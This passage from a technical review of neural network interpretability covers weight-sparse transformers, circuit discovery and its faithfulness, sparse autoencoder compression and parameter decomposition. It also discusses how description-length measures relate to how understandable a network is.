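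One reply is that people can understand something one part and one level of detail at a time. Simon observes that people who draw a face usually start with the outline, then add the eyes and mouth, then the eyelids and lashes. A long explanation can likewise start with a short overview, then give a page on each part, then further detail. With Strevens's black boxes, too, a reader can rely on a part's stated job and look inside only if necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding calls a good map of Manhattan a vehicle of understanding, because people can use it to grasp how the streets are related without memorising it first.

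The reply works only if the layers leave out little that matters. Simon points out that an outline has no place for connections between details in different parts, so these tend to get lost. The loss is small in a nearly decomposable system, but it could be serious in a neural network with many connections between its parts. Gross and colleagues also found that errors accumulate, so explanations that are each nearly right may together guarantee nothing about the whole.

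So the total length matters less than how much a reader has to use at once to answer a particular question. For the Linux keyboard question, that may be a few hundred lines. To tell whether any part of Linux could leak a password, a reader may need nearly all of the code, unless the system's design confines passwords to a few parts.

### Which properties are needed together?

The modular-addition network shows that some of these properties can replace others. Its units form groups by frequency, but every unit in a group contributes to the score of every answer, so nobody can work out an answer by reading a few units. People can still understand the layer because one formula covers all its units. No such formula could cover both a keyboard driver and a file system, so a reader of Linux needs to be able to study each separately. Abstraction helps most when a system has many similar parts, while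 modularity and locality help most when its parts are different. Understanding a large language model probably requires all three, because it stores many unrelated facts but may look them up in a uniform way.

A short description must also give correct answers to what-if questions, and the reader must be able to work those answers out. An elegant formula that wrongly predicts what happens when someone removes a unit doesn't explain how the network works. If the reader can get the right answers only by running the description, they are no better off than with the weight file. The description therefore needs terms the reader knows or can learn, and few enough steps for the reader to carry out. Abstraction, modularity and locality are ways to keep those steps few, and a description needs whichever of them suits the system.

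## Why do networks trained to be sparse have readable circuits?

Training a network with few connections can make it easier to interpret, whereas pruning connections after training doesn't reliably do so. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while keeping almost all of their weights at zero. The researchers could then trace, connection by connection, how the models did a few simple tasks. This is the best experimental evidence that removing weights can help people understand a network.

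### Training with few connections

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each place in this list is called a channel. Every layer reads from the channels and adds its results to them for later layers to use. In an ordinary transformer each unit connects to every channel, but in the sparsest of these models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

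Each training step began with an ordinary update to all the weights. The program then kept the largest weights in each matrix, regardless of sign, up to a limit, and set the others to zero. If six weights are 0.9, −0.05, 0.4, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.02, and the limit is two, the program keeps only 0.9 and −0.7. The next update changes all six again, including the zeros, so a weight that was set to zero can be kept if it becomes one of the two largest. At first the limit allowed all the weights to be kept, and it fell over the first half of training.

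This procedure discourages a network from spreading one feature over many channels. A unit needs 100 weights to read a feature spread over 100 channels, but only one if the feature has its own channel. When weights are scarce, training therefore favours dedicated channels. Pruning after ordinary training probably comes too late to have this effect, because the features already overlap by then.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

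Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, since the two need different commands.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers attached a switch to every node, meaning every unit and every channel that a layer reads or writes. They then trained the switches to keep the model's error on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. A node switched off stays at its average activation over the training text. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

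The team measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Switching off only the circuits' nodes badly damaged the full model's performance on the tasks, which showed that the circuits were also necessary for them.

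Zhang (2026) found in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that pruning a trained image classifier had no such benefit, as the pruned network's circuits had slightly more nodes than the original's. Dense language models can also have circuits with fairly few units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 units were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. But each unit in a dense model may have thousands of connections, so even a circuit with few units can have many connections to trace.

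### Closing a string

A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first layer, two units respond to the opening quotation mark: a quote detector, which is active for both single and double marks, and a quote classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a much later layer uses both results. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies values mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. Here the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The model then closes the string with the same type of mark.

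Someone who knows this can work out what the model will do with a new string, and what would happen if the classifier's sign were reversed. The two units and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, so a reader who began with these parts would have only 32 others to rule out. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance, but some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training text.

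### Counting brackets

In a second task, the model has to decide whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. An ordinary list needs one, and a list inside another list needs two. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a bracket detector.
2. An attention head attends equally to all the tokens so far, which gives the average of the detector's activations.
3. A second head acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets.

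The second step is a flawed way to count. Suppose the model closes two brackets when the average is above a threshold of 0.15, and one when it is below. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so the model closes the right number in both cases. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of only 0.05, and the model closes one bracket when it should close two.

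Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full, unpruned model. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before an ordinary list would make the model close two brackets. Dense models of similar ability make the long-list mistake too. The explanation therefore passes two of the tests for understanding, because it predicts behaviour on new inputs and applies to related networks.

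Reaching this level of understanding took a researcher about a day per circuit, including removing leftover nodes by hand. The team worked through three circuits by hand and could only partly explain the third, which tracks a variable's type. Even the bracket circuit is less isolated than it looks in a diagram. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that the team left out as redundant or unimportant have another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could have traced this circuit without examples of the task, and acknowledges that circuit size is therefore only a proxy for how readable a circuit is.

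### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the difference was weaker and less consistent on the third. But some of the circuits didn't match what the full network was doing.

One test used a nonsensical task in which the model had to continue a phrase such as "when Leo ran," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Choosing which nodes to switch off can therefore create a behaviour as well as reveal one.

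Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him" because the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the examples used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. These two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full network was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must have been relying mainly on the first rule. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs nevertheless produced a circuit that got nearly all of them wrong.

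Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the "he" or "she" circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different kind of circuit diagram, and tries to prevent it by searching for the removals that would do the most damage. Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They are also weaker evidence against the bracket explanation, because its predictions came true in the unpruned model.

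A circuit may also apply to only one wording of a task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested whether GPT-2 matched verbs to subjects in many sentences. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no edges with those for the other. The team hoped that a model with few connections would have to use one circuit for every wording, but found no strong evidence of this. A reader who understands a sparse model's circuit for one set of prompts may still be unable to predict how the model handles the same task when it is worded differently.

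### A longer description that is easier to read

The most important result on how description length relates to understanding comes from widening the network. Gao and colleagues added units and channels to each layer while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. The wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits, but they took more bits to describe because each nonzero weight could be in more places.

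The table shows the effect for one weight matrix with 10,000 nonzero weights of 16 bits each. The positions of these weights are encoded by numbering the possible choices, as in the earlier example of the pruned network of 1,000 weights.

| | Narrow matrix | Wide matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Channels × units | 1,000 × 1,000 | 2,000 × 2,000 |
| Nonzero weights | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average connections per unit | 10 | 5 |
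| Bits for the values | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Bits for the positions | about 80,800 | about 100,800 |
| Total bits | about 240,800 | about 260,800 |

The wide matrix has four times as many possible positions, so specifying each one takes about two more bits. Its description is 8% longer, but a reader has half as many connections to check to find out what affects a unit.

In this comparison, "easier to read" means that the circuits had fewer edges, so the result compares two lengths. The description of the whole network grew, while the part needed for one task shrank. The comparison also covers only L(M) and leaves out L(D | M), which here is the number of bits needed to encode the training text using the network. Two extra bits for each of ten million nonzero weights would add 20 million bits to the wider network's description. If that network saved 0.01 bits per token on a training text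 of 35 billion tokens, it would save 350 million bits. The two-part total could therefore be smaller for the wider network, even though its own description is longer.

Gao and colleagues also tried a measure of readability that doesn't count edges. They forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values and checked whether the circuit still worked. If it does, a reader needs to know only when each node is on, not how strongly. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to do better on this test, though the results were noisy. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but generally made the test results worse, so a sparser network is not easier to read in every respect.

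Limiting activations instead of weights can have a similar effect. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 units, but only the eight most active keep their activations at any time. To score the units, they had a language model describe what activated each one, then use the description to judge which of 20 new examples would activate it.

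| Network | Units per layer | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight active units | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, equally wide | 8,192 | 66.7% |

The clearest network has eight times as many units per layer as the dense network that predicts equally well, so its weights take far more bits to write down. The dense network of the same width has just as many weights but is much less clear, so extra length by itself explains little of the improvement. The extra length helps mainly by letting each unit specialise.

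### When does each weight matter?

A circuit describes what a group of weights does on one chosen task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a role that can be described across all kinds of text. Their approach also avoids the pruning step that Drori criticised.

They first set one weight to zero and found where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One rule was that a weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

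To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. The recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, and called the share repaired this way the inverse. The rule's score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.300 to 2.310. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.302, so the recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.309, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text. Without the limit on coverage, a rule that always applies would get a perfect score. A random rule that covered half of the text would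 score about 0.5.

A rule might still fit only by chance the passages it came from, so the researchers tested the best rule for each weight on fresh text. The strictest test required the average score over ten fresh samples to pass reliably.

| Model | Rule passes on the original text | Passes on one fresh sample | Passes reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
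| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to samples of nonzero weights. On the original text, the rules for Pythia-70M looked about a third as successful as those for Gao and colleagues' model, but almost none of the Pythia rules passed repeated testing. The gap between sparse and dense models remained when the researchers changed the pass mark or used a different language model to write the rules.

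Some units' input weights show finer distinctions than their activations do. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights matter for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. A reader who looked only at the unit's activations would see a general number detector.

No reliable rule was found for most of the nonzero weights, even in the sparse models, but these weights may still have describable roles. Many have effects so small that random variation hides them, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects did have a reliable rule. The rules also had to refer to nearby tokens, so they could not express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could look back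 a few tokens scored 0.83. Stronger language models found more rules, with differences of up to 30 percentage points. For these reasons, the percentages of weights with reliable rules are better read as minimums. But nobody has shown that a better method would find rules for the remaining weights, and some may take part in so many calculations that no short rule covers them.

The dense models' low figures show that single weights are a poor place to look for meaning in a dense network. Many weights may carry a feature together, so each has little effect by itself. The network might still be readable in larger pieces.

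A rule for when a weight matters also leaves out what the weight contributes. A reader can use it to predict where removing the weight will change the model's output, but not what the new output will be. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that weights fixed at zero are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse model's weights have an explanation. A heavily pruned network would also be mostly explained by that standard, so the nonzero weights are the better test.

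### What sparsity costs

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes it worse at predicting text. A wider model can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers. One common processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion of other kinds. Nonzero weights scattered among zeros don't fit into full blocks, so the processor either wastes time on the zeros or uses its slower circuits. Training also calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets back to zero.

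Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but he accepts it because weight sparsity is a straightforward way to guarantee that parts interact with few others. This drawback has kept the models small. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues report that it is still hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than even GPT-2 has.

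More efficient training might not be enough. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and accept that some behaviour may have no simple description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even the existing small models remain unexplained.

One way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to use them to study dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and a dense model together, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations from one to the other. They then changed the quote classifier in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with a single quote when it had opened with a double quote. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect, and the team calls these results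 preliminary.

Another way is to rewrite a finished dense model in a sparse form. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB.

This creates a set of intermediate units between A and B, each of which reads from a few channels through A and writes to a few through B. The team rewrote all 48 attention and unit-layer matrices of GPT-2 using about 27 million nonzero weights, then adjusted those weights with further training. The rewritten model predicted text about as well as a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights, and used less than 1% as much training text. On two tasks, the two models' circuits needed a similar number of connections. On two others, removing the circuit affected the rewritten model but had little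 effect on the model trained to be sparse.

Yan and colleagues also tried two ways of splitting a matrix into two dense factors that reproduce it exactly. The resulting circuits needed more connections to do the same tasks, so the advantage came from the sparse connections, not just from the intermediate units. In the largest model they tested, which has 27 billion weights, they replaced only one matrix. They did little to check whether people can read the new units. They examined six units from a circuit that compares numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

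## Can description length be measured so that shorter means clearer?

Widening a sparse transformer made its circuits smaller, even though the wider network took more bits to write down. If shorter is to mean clearer, length therefore has to measure something other than the size of the weight file. Researchers have tried counting the bits needed to describe a network's activations, the parts of its weights that matter for one input, and how those parts relate to human concepts. A lookup table that explains nothing can score well on several of these measures, so researchers have added rules to exclude it.

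### Counting the bits in activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the minimum description length principle to the feature dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Suppose one person wants to send another the activations for a long text, and both have the dictionary. For each token, the sender lists the active entries and how strongly each one is active. If the dictionary has D entries, L₀ of them are active at a time, and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

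L₀ (B + log₂ D)

bits per token. The log₂ D bits name an entry.

One dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active for each token. Each active entry takes 14.6 bits to identify and seven bits to give its strength, so the message takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the dictionary, because the dictionary reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations.

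Researchers usually train SAEs to keep few entries active, on the assumption that a shorter list is easier to understand. A dictionary could keep only one entry active by having a separate entry for every possible text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying one token takes about 15.6 bits, and researchers train its SAEs on stretches of 128 tokens. Identifying a whole stretch therefore takes about 1,999 bits, and adding 7 bits for the entry's strength gives 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits because they multiply 1,999 by seven where their formula adds seven. Their conclusion that the sparsest code is not the shortest still holds, because 2,006 bits is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

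The text itself would be a far shorter code than any of these, at about 16 bits per token. GPT-2's activations depend only on the text it reads, so someone who has GPT-2 can recover every activation exactly. This code explains nothing about the activations, because its decoder is the network that the reader wanted to understand.

Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes with a requirement they call independent additivity. A reader must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features must be the sum of their separate explanations. An SAE meets the mathematical part of this requirement because its decoder only adds entries. GPT-2 doesn't, because each word's contribution to the activations depends on the other words. Without this requirement, a reader of a 25,000-entry dictionary might have to consider more than 312 million pairs of features.

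Description length and sparsity can also favour different dictionaries. Suppose half of all texts are in French and half are about law, independently of each other. A dictionary with an entry for each property has one active entry on average, and recording which properties are present takes two bits. Another dictionary might have three entries, for "French and legal", "French only" and "legal only". It is sparser, with 0.75 active entries on average, but its description is longer, because coding each entry separately takes 2.43 bits. If instead 45% of texts had both properties and 5% had each one alone, the three entries would take 1.57 bits and the two entries would still take two, because the combination would be common enough for a separate entry to shorten the description.

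Hierarchies give a similar result. If half of all texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits. Recording whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird takes only 1.5 bits. This arrangement is less sparse, since both entries are active for a bird, but it includes the useful fact that birds are animals.

To test the principle, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those that reproduced the images equally well. The entries looked like whole digits from the training images when very few were active, and like small spots when many were. The description was shortest between these extremes, where the entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but the team judged the entries by looking at samples and didn't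 test whether they helped anyone predict anything.

The formula also leaves out the length of the dictionary, because the sender transmits it only once. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768, or 19.2 million, numbers. At eight bits each, they take up about 154 million bits, which is only 0.15 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. But a human reader has to learn what the 25,000 entries mean before any of the short messages make sense, and that may be most of the work of understanding them.

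### Splitting the weights into simple parts

A dictionary of features describes what a network represents, but not how its weights compute one representation from another. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a short description of the weights. They write the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that few components matter for any one input.

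Take a layer that receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs 3a + b and a + 3b. All four weights are nonzero, so a reader who looks at one weight at a time will find no division into parts. But the outputs can also be written as

2(a + b) + (a − b) and 2(a + b) − (a − b).

One component responds to the sum of the inputs a and b, and the other to their difference. When a = b, the difference is zero, so removing its component doesn't change the output. The same is true of the component for the sum when a = −b.

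Braun and colleagues derive three requirements from the minimum description length principle. The components must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be necessary for each input, and each should be as simple as possible. A component is simpler when it involves fewer layers and fewer independent directions within each layer. A component can still cross several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in many units across different layers, a single component could contain all the relevant weights.

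Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) recovered the known mechanisms of three small networks that researchers had designed as tests. It needed too much memory for larger networks, because every component took as much memory as the whole network. Users also had to guess in advance how many components each input would need.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use fewer computing resources by building components from smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix, detects one pattern in the matrix's input and adds one pattern to its output. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns contains about 2.4 million weights, but each piece takes only 3,840 numbers to describe. A small auxiliary network estimates how much each piece matters for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

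During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between its estimated importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 0.6 keeps between 60% and 100% of its strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can lose any amount. Training penalises changes in the network's output. It also penalises high importance, because otherwise SPD could keep the output the same by giving every piece an importance of 1. SPD worked on the earlier test networks and on two harder ones, all of which were small and had known mechanisms.

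### A lookup table with one item per input

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which adds a search for the removals that do the most damage. The paper gives a counterexample that shows why such a strict test is necessary. Someone could create a separate component for each training input, with weights chosen to give the right output on that input, and then add one more component so that the total equals the original weights. Each input's description would contain only one component, but the full set of components would be a lookup table of the training data.

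Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by the weights 1 and 2 and adds the results. On the inputs (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), it outputs 3, 4 and 7. The following components reproduce these outputs:

| Component | Weights | Input it covers | Output on that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| B | (0, 4) | (2, 1) | 4 |
| C | (7, 0) | (1, 3) | 7 |
| Remainder | (−9, −2) | None | – |

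The four components add up to (1, 2), as they should, and each input needs only one of them. But you could write down A, B and C without looking inside the network. They don't show that the network doubles its second input, or what it will do with a new input such as (2, 2).

VPD rules out this decomposition by requiring that the unneeded components be removable in any combination, fully or partially. On the input (1, 1), the output is 3 whether all four components are present or only A is. If C and the remainder are removed but B is kept, the combined weights are (3, 4) and the output is 7. B therefore affects the output on this input, so the one-item description fails the test.

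A decomposition into (1, 0) and (0, 2) passes. On the input (5, 0), removing or halving the second component has no effect. On (1, 1), both components matter, so the description is longer than the lookup table's, but it shows how the network calculates its answer.

The requirement also lets a reader combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains the output on another input, keeping both sets should give the right output on each. With the lookup table, keeping A and B together gives the wrong output on both of their inputs.

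VPD also penalises components that many inputs need, which encourages it to separate unrelated jobs. This penalty alone would favour the lookup table, because each invented component serves only one input. A preference for short, specialised descriptions can therefore make the problem worse unless the components must also pass the removal test.

### Testing the components of a language model

The VPD team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The finished decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces available for the model's 24 main weight matrices. On average, 205 of those 9,972 pieces, about 2%, mattered for a given token. Specifying which 205 takes roughly 1,440 bits if the reader already has the full list.

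Using only the needed pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the short descriptions leave out some of what it later learned. Most of the pieces seemed to respond to recognisable kinds of text.

The team then searched for the most damaging ways to remove pieces that the method had labelled unneeded. They measured the damage as the divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models, which is zero if the outputs agree.

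| Steps of search | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 11. After 320 steps, removing supposedly unneeded pieces had made the model far worse than that. Some combinations of these pieces clearly matter, even though the descriptions of individual inputs leave them out.

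The team doesn't think complete robustness is desirable. Parts of a network that a given input doesn't use can still produce a little random interference, and a determined search can find a combination whose small effects add up. Requiring resistance to every such combination might rule out a correct and useful decomposition. They suggest testing the removals that someone is likely to make in practice, but acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness explanations need to combine reliably. Until this is known, a reader can't be sure that the short descriptions of separate inputs together explain the whole model.

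In one experiment, the team predicted the effect of changing a component. They found one that was active when the model was completing an emoticon and rewrote its output pattern to make the letter "o" more likely. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The team had also chosen the task because it seemed to involve only a few specialised components.

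Even a perfectly robust decomposition might leave the calculation hard to follow. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation. Two simple pieces may interact in a complicated way when a unit applies its rule to their combined output. The team's diagrams show how strongly each piece influenced later ones, but nobody can calculate the model's output from a diagram without running the model. The team's measure of a piece's simplicity is also a proxy, and they know of no general measure to replace it.

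### Charging for interpretation

Gauderis and colleagues add the missing cost explicitly. They define the total length of an interpretation I of a model M as

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I).

The representation cost, L_rep, covers a diagram of how the parts connect and a description of what each part calculates. The interpretation cost, L_int, covers the information needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has.

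They illustrate the representation cost with a small classifier that uses 64 input features to identify two kinds of animal and two colours. Each weight takes eight bits, and each part or connection in the diagram takes 16. Treating the classifier as a single block takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into three blocks reduces this to 1,824, but the colour block still receives four numbers that the animal block also uses. If those numbers don't affect the colour, cutting the connection removes eight weights and one connection from the description, reducing it to 1,744 bits. A reader can then also study the colour block without knowing anything about the animal block, so the description is both shorter and clearer.

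They don't always improve together. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a shorter decomposition may replace parts that correspond simply to human concepts with parts that don't. Their parsimony criterion states that a compressed version M′ gives a shorter total only if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′, I) − L_int(M, I).

A new decomposition must save at least as many bits in representing the network as it adds in interpreting it, or the total description length rises. Suppose a network takes 2,000 bits to represent and 500 to interpret. A new decomposition saves 400 bits of representation but uses unfamiliar concepts that add 600 bits of interpretation. The total rises from 2,500 to 2,700 bits, so the network is harder to explain even though its representation is shorter.

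The result may change if the unfamiliar concepts also apply to other networks. If a second network allowed the same saving with the same concepts, the two decompositions would save 800 bits in total, while the reader would need the 600 bits for the concepts only once. So whether a compression is worthwhile can depend on how many networks someone wants to understand.

Gauderis and colleagues also prove that the total is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation. Reducing the total lowers this limit, but the shortest explanation may already have been well below it. The criterion is best understood as a way to compare two worked-out interpretations, because it doesn't determine how short an explanation could be.

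### Do networks use ideas that people can understand?

Most compression methods reduce only the representation cost, because a computer can calculate it without measuring anyone's understanding. To justify this, Gauderis and colleagues rely on the principle of explanatory optimism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand the general methods that networks learn. Gauderis and colleagues use a weaker version, which covers only most of a network's important behaviour. If the conjecture is true, removing everything inessential from a network should leave regularities that people can recognise.

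Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the principle holds. Their argument gives researchers a reason to hope that the principle is true, but it isn't evidence that it is. They also observe that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people.

A concept that isn't obvious may still be learnable. Few people would think of adding two numbers by averaging their positions on several circles, but someone who knows trigonometry can follow the modular-addition network once the method is explained. This supports a version of the conjecture in which people may need to study before they understand. It also means the effort of interpretation can be high at first and fall as people learn.

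The successes so far are weaker evidence about what "most" important behaviour is like, because researchers have usually chosen tasks that looked simple or had a known mathematical structure. They also found no reliable rule for most of the nonzero weights in the sparse transformers. "Important" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on what people have managed to explain. Gauderis and colleagues would let the compression method keep whatever contributes most to an accuracy score, but a rare behaviour may hardly affect average accuracy and still matter a great deal to users.

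Gauderis and colleagues propose designing the code to give shorter descriptions to decompositions that researchers expect to be interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If description length ranks decompositions by how hard they actually are to interpret, every compression satisfies the parsimony criterion.

This guarantee depends entirely on getting the order right. Gauderis and colleagues say that their formal results don't assume the conjecture, and that if a network has no simpler interpretation, attempts to compress it will fail and reveal this. But failed compression reveals this only if the code accurately tracks interpretation cost. If researchers wrongly expect sparse decompositions to be clear, the code can give an unclear sparse decomposition a shorter description, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

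### When any algorithm fits any network

Any measure of how hard an explanation is to interpret has to include the work of matching the explanation to the network. Otherwise, even a wrong explanation can appear to fit perfectly. For example, a network might be given two pairs of shapes and have to answer yes if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. A simple algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. To test whether the network works this way, researchers can look for the first pair's result in its activations.

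Suppose the network's input is circle, circle, square, square, so both pairs match and the answer is yes. A second input is circle, star, square, square. Researchers take the activations that supposedly represent "the first pair doesn't match" from the second input and insert them while the network processes the first input. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, its answer should change to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted result.

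The first step is to specify an alignment map, which defines how the algorithm's variables correspond to the network's activations. A simple map assigns each variable to particular units. A linear map first applies a fixed rotation to the activations, so a variable can be spread over many units. A non-linear map can itself be a neural network.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm for a task will match any network that solves the task if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, that some setting of each layer's activations produces each output, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

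The proof works because every input produces distinct activations. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to identify the input and find the value that the proposed algorithm would have calculated. After a swap, the map can choose activations that make the network give the predicted answer. Because the map can do these computations itself, the algorithm may have nothing to do with how the network works. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Like VPD's counterexample, it amounts to a lookup table, but here the table is in the map.

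Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family and a task like the one with Mary and John, in which the model must name the person who receives something. With non-linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. These non-linear maps also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps was close to perfect only in the fully trained larger model, and it rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

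The non-linear maps failed on names that had not occurred in training, so testing a map on new cases is a good way to catch some false matches. It can miss others, because many of the maps worked on new examples with familiar names.

Allowing only linear maps would exclude the known false matches, but it might also exclude some correct explanations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks that store sequences of symbols in a form no linear map can separate. It reports that no one had found a pretrained large language model that represents a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. A linear restriction may be a sensible working assumption for language models unless researchers find a clear exception.

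The same paper compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that under loose enough rules almost any physical system carries out any computation. It adds that the complicated maps have some use, because someone who has one can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. They can answer questions about what would happen if a variable had a different value, but only by running the map, which may be as hard to understand as the network.

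A fair comparison should therefore count the length of the map along with the algorithm and its errors:

L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(errors).

A rotation of a layer of 16 activations has 120 adjustable numbers, which take 960 bits at eight bits each. A map that records a separate yes/no value for each of 10,000 inputs could take 10,000 bits.

If the map can be any program, the measure has to limit running time as well as count length, as epiplexity does. Otherwise, a short program could try one input after another until it found the one that produced the given activations, run the proposed algorithm on that input, and search for activations that gave the desired output. This program might take an impossibly long time, but it would add few bits to the description.

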